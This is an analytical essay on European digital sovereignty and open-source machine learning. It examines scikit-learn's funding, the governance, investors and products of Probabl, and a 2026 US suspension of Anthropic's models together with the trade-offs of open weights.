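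A hospital that moves its readmission forecasts from an American cloud service to scikit-learn on its own computer becomes more independent in Varoquaux's sense. But Lechelle told the deputies that European sovereignty is close to zero "in volume of purchases", and the hospital's move would not raise that figure because it buys nothing from a European supplier. Switching to a French cloud that is just as hard to leave would raise the figure without making the hospital any more independent.

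French public bodies combine these ideas with a concern for the state's own freedom of action. Deputy Cyrielle Chatelain's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), from the inquiry that heard Lechelle, refers in its title to the risks to France's independence. At Lechelle's hearing, Chatelain defended regulation as a way to protect people, particularly children, and asked why technology companies spend so much on lobbying if, as the witnesses suggested, economic regulation doesn't work. CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, criticises the state itself. Its *Souveraineté numérique* finds public funding insufficient, governance fragmented, and the potential of digital commons under-used. According to the news site ActuIA, the council rejects sovereignty as simple national preference and proposes a "Digital Commons Factory".

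### The suspension of June 2026

The danger of depending on American AI was mostly hypothetical until 12 June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic confirmed the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

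The letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

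Baker uses the episode to argue, correctly, that people outside Europe can give and take away Europe's access to the best AI. The practical harm was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available and the ban lasted 18 days. A phone company that used Fable 5 to write its scikit-learn code would have switched to another model, and its existing predictions would have continued. A company that had built its customer service around Fable 5 would have had more trouble.

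### American chips and corporate code

Lechelle argues that open-source software can make Europe more independent even when it runs on American chips in American data centres. Europe owns its chips once it has bought them, but it rents almost every layer above them. Nobody can switch off a processor in a Lyon hospital by changing a contract, and European suppliers can replace the rented layers one at a time.

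This works for a few years at a time. Chips wear out or become obsolete, and the US government has already restricted sales of advanced ones to China. Lechelle himself expects Europe to need 10 to 20 years to catch up in making them. Small models depend less on these chips, since most of scikit-learn doesn't need a GPU. But Estève's download figures suggest that many people run it on rented machines.

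Another problem is that large companies are among the main beneficiaries of open source. Google built Android on Linux, and Amazon and Meta relied on Linux for their early servers. Linux remained open, but the companies built private businesses on it. Baker knows the problem from Mozilla. Firefox changed the browser market after 2004, but Google launched Chrome, promoted it on its own heavily visited pages and made it the default on Android. Firefox now has a small share of the market. Microsoft now builds its browser on Chrome's core, which is also open source.

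Baker concludes that, beyond a licence, a project needs independent governance, a product that people want and a way to reach them. Good governance can at least protect the code. When Oracle acquired the open-source database MySQL, MySQL's founders copied the code and continued it as MariaDB under a separate foundation. A commercial company based on MariaDB later struggled and ended up owned by a private equity firm, but the open project survived. This shows that openness can stop a company from taking a tool away from its users, but not that it can stop the company from dominating the market.

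### Misuse of open models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do on their own machines. In June, Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 within hours, and it was keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks. If the weights had been public, the government's order would have achieved very little.

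Baker rejects the idea that "secret is safer". People used to tell Mozilla that its open process made Firefox insecure. But volunteers found flaws, Mozilla paid rewards for reporting them, and Baker says the browser raised the standard for the whole industry. She adds that closed companies can hide their mistakes, and outsiders have to trust the brand.

This is a good reply when the danger is a fault in the software, because openness helps people find the fault and an update then protects most users. It is much weaker when the danger is that someone uses a model that works well to attack a hospital, because the attacker can keep using the old version after an update. No government can switch off open weights, which makes them attractive for sovereignty but also risky.

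How much this objection affects Varoquaux's case depends on which models he means. A criminal could use TabICL for little beyond making better predictions from tables. The objection applies to open versions of the most capable general models, which a defence of small open tools doesn't have to include.

### Who gains from open weights

Such models are now widely used. Chinese open-weight models recently reached a 41% share of downloads, ahead of American ones, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In mid-July 2026, according to Baker, the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, were all open models from Chinese firms.

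This does spread some power. A customer who can get most of the performance from a model that any cloud can host has more bargaining power with OpenAI. No one can withdraw a version that people have already downloaded. So the 2024 paper's picture of a few American gatekeepers needs some correction.

But whoever trains a model still controls the next version. Baker says that users of the Chinese models learn little about the training data or the developers' decisions. Users may have the right to continue developing a model themselves, but they would lack the experience to do it well, so she advises anyone who adopts one to have an exit plan. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. A European company that replaced Claude with a downloaded Chinese model would be safe from a sudden shutdown, but could be stuck with an ageing model.

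Open weights can also suit the cloud companies, because most customers can't run a very large model on their own machines. If Amazon, one of the largest of these companies, gave away a capable model, it would forgo income from selling the model but could still make money by renting customers the computers to run it.

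## Paying for open-source maintenance, and why Probabl exists

Unlike cloud companies, scikit-learn's developers have no computers to rent out. In a June 2024 blog post, Varoquaux wrote that people make fortunes in software through competitive advantages, lock-in or selling access to data. A good library rules all of these out. Scikit-learn doesn't depend on any vendor, installs easily and is light enough for a laptop, so users have little reason to pay and can leave whenever they like.

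### Why so few users pay

Suppose scikit-learn costs €2 million a year to maintain, and 1,000 companies each gain €20,000 a year from it (the numbers are invented). Together they gain ten times the cost. But no single company would pay €2 million for a gain of €20,000, and each gets the benefit anyway if somebody else pays. The developers of an open-source library can't cut off companies that don't pay, as a seller of closed software can.

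Scikit-learn's BSD licence also lets companies build closed products on the code. Varoquaux names Splunk, which sells data-analysis software, and SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, among the products that profit from such libraries without helping "in any way". That is a bit too strong, since Osborne (2024), in *Public-Private Funding Models in Open Source Software Development*, reports that Google staff made up 3.7% of the people who had proposed changes to scikit-learn's code, and staff at Amazon and its cloud arm made up 1.4%. But somebody has to review each proposal, and François Goupil, then the project's community manager, told Osborne that these contributions add to the maintainers' workload. He would rather the companies paid for a developer.

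Varoquaux adds that senior managers barely know scikit-learn exists, because it isn't a line in their budget. An engineer who wants her employer to contribute has to start by explaining what the library is.

### From spare time to state money

Volunteers have done much of the work from the start. From 2010, Inria also paid some developers and gave them offices, which Osborne estimates cost roughly €1.5 million in total. Research grants helped too, but they run out, and Inria could not offer the maintainers permanent jobs, so in 2018 the team set up a consortium under Inria's foundation. Member companies pay a yearly fee and, in return, advise on the technical plans and tell the maintainers how they use the library. Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, the insurer AXA and the fashion house Chanel have all been members.

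In November 2021, the French government announced a €32 million grant, about twenty times Inria's estimated contribution over more than a decade. Its letter to the team called for a "data-science commons", meaning a wider set of open tools around scikit-learn. According to Varoquaux, the state wanted to keep some technological autonomy over sensitive data.

The government made the grant conditional on a plan for the project to sustain itself, backed by private investment. One maintainer told Osborne that the team had to match the grant, half from companies and half from other public bodies in Europe. That works out at €16 million from each. An official explained that open source is a product "that cannot be valued on the market", so the finance ministry wanted a measurable return and took months to give its approval.

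The government presumably didn't want to pay for maintenance forever, though it is a little odd to fund a commons because the market won't and then use the market to test that decision. Varoquaux admits that business plans are not his strength. He and Goupil turned to Lechelle, and the plan became a company.

### How the developers judged their funders

Osborne, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied the project just before that happened. Between November 2021 and April 2023 he held 25 interviews with maintainers and funders, including two government officials and representatives of three sponsoring companies. He also visited the team's office, read internal documents and checked his findings with his interviewees.

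The maintainers valued sponsors for their practical knowledge as well as their money, because sponsors use scikit-learn in real projects and notice what doesn't work. But sponsors also have their own agendas. Nvidia paid for a full-time maintainer who worked on making the library run on its chips, which the team welcomed. Another sponsor asked for changes that two maintainers regarded as free advertising, and the team refused. One company left the consortium after a disagreement.

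State funding was larger and lasted longer. Adrin Jalali, one of the maintainers, said it secured the project for at least five years. But the officials knew less about the work. At first they overlooked maintenance and asked for deep-learning tools to rival PyTorch and TensorFlow, the libraries that came out of Meta and Google. The maintainers objected that this wasn't their speciality, and the officials gave way. The government also wanted open-source tools that would not compete with French companies, which is difficult because a free tool competes with any company that sells a similar one. Seventeen months after the announcement, the first instalment still hadn't arrived.

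Osborne concludes that a project should have several kinds of funder, so that it can refuse any one of them. Goupil thought it would be dangerous to rely only on companies or only on the French state, partly because foreign contributors might feel that France had bought the project.

This seems right for scikit-learn, but few projects could copy it. Julien Jerphanion, another maintainer, mentioned OpenBLAS, a library of fast numerical routines that much scientific software depends on. Two people maintain it, and most users have never heard of it. If OpenBLAS has no sponsors, advice to diversify them wouldn't help much.

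The study also relies mainly on people who received the money, and Goupil reviewed a draft. Osborne has since written for Probabl's blog, including a post with Varoquaux. None of this makes the findings wrong, but they cover the arrangement that Probabl replaced, so they aren't evidence of how developers judge the company.

### "Money is power"

Varoquaux gave a more personal reason for turning to business in the speech on his Order of Merit, which he posted in October 2025. He had wanted to use open source to make science and digital tools available to everyone. Two decades later, he said, "we have won", because open source is everywhere. But he called the victory "bitter" and asked what good the free software had done if Elon Musk could buy the channel through which it acts and turn it into "a fascist machine".

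"Money is power", Varoquaux said, because it can buy Twitter or finance Wikipedia. He therefore argued that science and open source need economic ambitions. He was surprised by his own interest in commerce and finance, and did not want to reduce the world to economic motives.

The speech makes a good case that open source needs money, but a weaker one that it needs a company with investors. Wikipedia, his own example of money well used, is funded mainly by donations. Probabl may be able to pay for maintenance, but it can't do much about who owns social networks. Musk paid about $44 billion for Twitter, roughly two thousand times what Probabl has raised.

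The speech also came almost two years after the company's creation. In a June 2024 post, Varoquaux gave a more ordinary explanation for founding it: the state offered a lot of money and asked for a business plan. Both accounts may be true.

### How Probabl is meant to work

In February 2024, Inria's whole scikit-learn team moved to Probabl, and Jalali joined them. By June the company had nine people working on open source. It prioritized eight libraries, including joblib, which spreads computations over several processors, and fairlearn, which helps detect discrimination in models.

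Probabl planned to earn money from professional services, support and sponsorship agreements, and a product for large organisations. A bank whose analysts already use scikit-learn for free, for example, also has to control who can see each model, connect the software to its staff directory and satisfy its regulator. Volunteers rarely want to write that kind of software, so Probabl sells it. Some of the revenue pays for work on scikit-learn, which attracts more users, some of whom become customers.

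Varoquaux's model is Red Hat, which grew by selling services around Linux while helping to develop it. He ruled out two other common ways of making money from open source:

- **Open core** means giving away a basic version and keeping the best features proprietary. The company then has a reason to leave the free version incomplete.
- **Dual licensing** means offering the same code under two licences, usually a free one with strict conditions and a paid one without them.

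Probabl loses little by refusing dual licensing, because the BSD licence already lets companies use the code in closed products. It sacrifices more by giving up open core, because it then can't charge for a better version of the library itself.

The comparison with Red Hat is limited because a library needs less support than an operating system. A bank needs someone to call when its operating system fails at night, but it needs less help with a library that installs in a minute and has documentation like a textbook. These qualities prevent lock-in, but they also reduce demand for support. AI coding agents probably reduce it further, since they can answer many of the questions a consultant would. Probabl has adapted to this lower demand. Its main product now checks models for mistakes, including those in code written by AI, according to the research firm Verdantix.

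To keep the company to its purpose, Lechelle designed a structure that divides shares and board seats among three voting groups, or colleges: outside investors, founders and employees, and public institutions. Varoquaux doesn't give their relative weights in his post. If they were equal, any two colleges could outvote the third. Investors and founders both gain when the company's value rises, so they could outvote public institutions on the most important decisions.

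Probabl is also a mission-driven company, a French legal form that commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. In a December 2025 talk, Lechelle spoke of "societal" dividends alongside financial ones, according to inno3's *Commons AI session 2*. The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week* reports that the company's bylaws include its commitment to open source.

### Investors and products

Probabl first raised €5.5 million from backers including Mozilla Ventures and Apertu Capital, according to French Tech Journal's *Can Probabl.ai Catalyze Open-Source Innovation in Machine Learning?* In October 2025 it raised another €13 million, for a total of €18.5 million, according to Sifted's *Open-source startup powering Spotify and JP Morgan’s AI raises €13m seed* (2025). The French venture fund Serena and the hedge fund Capital Fund Management led the round. Mozilla Ventures took part again, as did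 the state-backed fund French Tech Souveraineté. The French state and Inria are shareholders in Probabl.

Lechelle told Sifted that most venture capitalists had been wary of co-owning a company with the government because they thought it would be too complicated politically. Capital Fund Management is an exception. It uses scikit-learn itself, so it would benefit from good maintenance even if its shares never paid off.

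Probabl's main product, Skore, became publicly available in March 2026. Its free, open-source library compares models, produces reports on how well they predict, and warns of mistakes in method. A paid platform lets teams store and share this work. Lechelle told The Innovator that customers can go back to running the open-source version themselves at any time. This fits Varoquaux's idea of independence, but Probabl therefore has to persuade its customers to stay each year. The company also sells training, certification and engineering services.

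By March, Probabl had also changed its management, with François Méro as chief executive and Lechelle as executive president. In June, the company announced a partnership with Intel to make scikit-learn run better on Intel hardware. Lechelle writes in *Intel and Probabl announce collaboration to accelerate scikit-learn* that the resulting improvements are "intended" to go back into the free library. The companies did not disclose the commercial terms.

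Probabl later signed an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" alongside Microsoft, Nvidia and over 270 other companies. In *Why Probabl signed the Open Weights open letter*, Méro gives reasons close to Varoquaux's, mainly wider access and less lock-in. Still, it is strange for a company that grew out of a French plan for digital sovereignty to sign a letter with that title, and Microsoft and Nvidia are among the firms that gain most from the race for scale.

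The €18.5 million came from investors, not from sales. It pays developers for a few years while Probabl finds out whether enough customers will buy what it sells.

### Who controls scikit-learn

News reports call Probabl the "exclusive operator" of scikit-learn, which makes it sound like the owner. In fact, control is divided:

| What | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Changes to the code and to the project's rules | Core contributors, by consensus or vote |
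| Decisions on which they can't agree | A technical committee of seven |
| Copyright in work by Inria's staff | Inria |
| The scikit-learn brand | Probabl operates it |
| The former Inria team's jobs and priorities | Probabl |
| Skore and the certification programme | Probabl |

Scikit-learn's core contributors adopted its governance rules in February 2019, before Probabl existed (Mueller, 2019, *New Governance document accepted!*). Under the current version, published by scikit-learn, two core contributors must approve an ordinary code change, and none may object. Bigger decisions go to a vote if discussion doesn't settle them, and need two-thirds of the votes cast. If no option gets that many, the technical committee decides, by simple majority if necessary. The document gives Probabl no role, so its staff take part as individuals.

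But the document doesn't limit how many of those individuals may have the same employer. Jalali, Varoquaux and Olivier Grisel all work for Probabl, so the company's staff hold at least three of the committee's seven seats and are at most one vote short of a majority. Low turnout would also help a group that votes together. Only 26 of the 49 eligible people voted on the 2019 rules, all in favour. At that turnout, nine people could block a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority, which would send it to the committee.

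Probabl's employees are more likely to gain influence from having time to do the work than from voting as a bloc, which there is no sign they do. Notes from 2024 describe a fortnightly planning meeting for maintainers, "in particular at probabl and Inria and maybe others". Volunteers with other jobs can't easily put in as much time, even if they have the same vote.

### Varoquaux's own interests

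In June 2024, Varoquaux explained that, as a civil servant, he had needed clearance to spend 10% of his time advising Probabl. He said that Inria paid his whole salary and the company paid him nothing. He also owned shares, but fewer than most of the other founders.

Since January 2026 Varoquaux has been chief science officer, with a say in the company's development strategy. His announcement doesn't mention his pay, hours or shares, so it is unclear how much of the earlier arrangement still applies. Even a small holding could become valuable. If he owned 1% and the company later sold for €100 million (both numbers are invented), he would receive €1 million.

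He also sits on scikit-learn's technical committee, so he has both a vote on the free library and a role in the company that sells products around it. An update as frank as the 2024 post would be useful.

### Where the design could fail

Venture funds eventually have to sell their shares, so Serena will want Probabl to grow and then find a buyer, as Red Hat did in IBM, or list on the stock market. A new owner might care less about the commons. Lechelle argues that the presence of the state and Inria protects the library, and he told Sifted, "We won't change the licence". This promise is fairly credible, because anyone could keep using and developing the existing code under the old licence. But it doesn't oblige a future owner to keep paying nine people, or anyone, to maintain the code.

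Enterprise work could also take effort away from the free library without Probabl breaking any promise. Skore's reports on model quality are free, but they belong to a project that Probabl runs, and some of them might otherwise have become part of scikit-learn. The same choice now arises for every new idea. Varoquaux's safeguard is the refusal of open core, which he says keeps the company's incentives aligned with making scikit-learn as complete as possible. Probabl would presumably also lose customers if it neglected the library, since Skore is built for people who use it. But that deters neglect only if the damage shows quickly, and a mature library can remain useful for years on the strength of past work.

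So far, the published evidence is fairly reassuring. In March 2026, Jalali listed the team's priorities for scikit-learn on Probabl's blog, with public boards for tracking the work. They include better tree-based models and routine maintenance, both of which benefit ordinary users. Grants from NASA, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the Wellcome Trust help pay for several of these priorities, so two years after the move, scikit-learn still depends partly on the kind of funding that Probabl was supposed to supplement with sales.

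Support for GPUs is first on the list. About 25 of the library's roughly 200 models already had it, at least in part, and in a demonstration by Grisel it made one task 15 times faster. Nvidia also wanted GPU support when it sponsored a maintainer. This is an odd first priority for a library whose co-founder argues that most people don't need such chips. But the team has chosen a method that works with several suppliers' hardware, and the only drawback for users without a GPU is that the developers might have spent the time on something else.

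Probabl has also tried to keep some of the work outside the company. One of the first things it did was write a grant application for a developer at Quansight, an American consultancy, with none of the money passing through Probabl. Further arrangements like this would do more to prevent dominance by one employer than the three colleges, which protect the company's mission but give outside contributors no vote.

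Those contributors seem to have published little about Probabl. The closest evidence comes from interviews Osborne did before the company existed. Jerphanion thought it important that people get paid, but said that if only paid people took part, "then something's missing". Two sponsors worried that the French government's money would politicise a global project. If contributors lost confidence in Probabl, they could copy the code and continue elsewhere, as MySQL's founders did, but they would probably have to give up the name and find another way to pay the maintainers.
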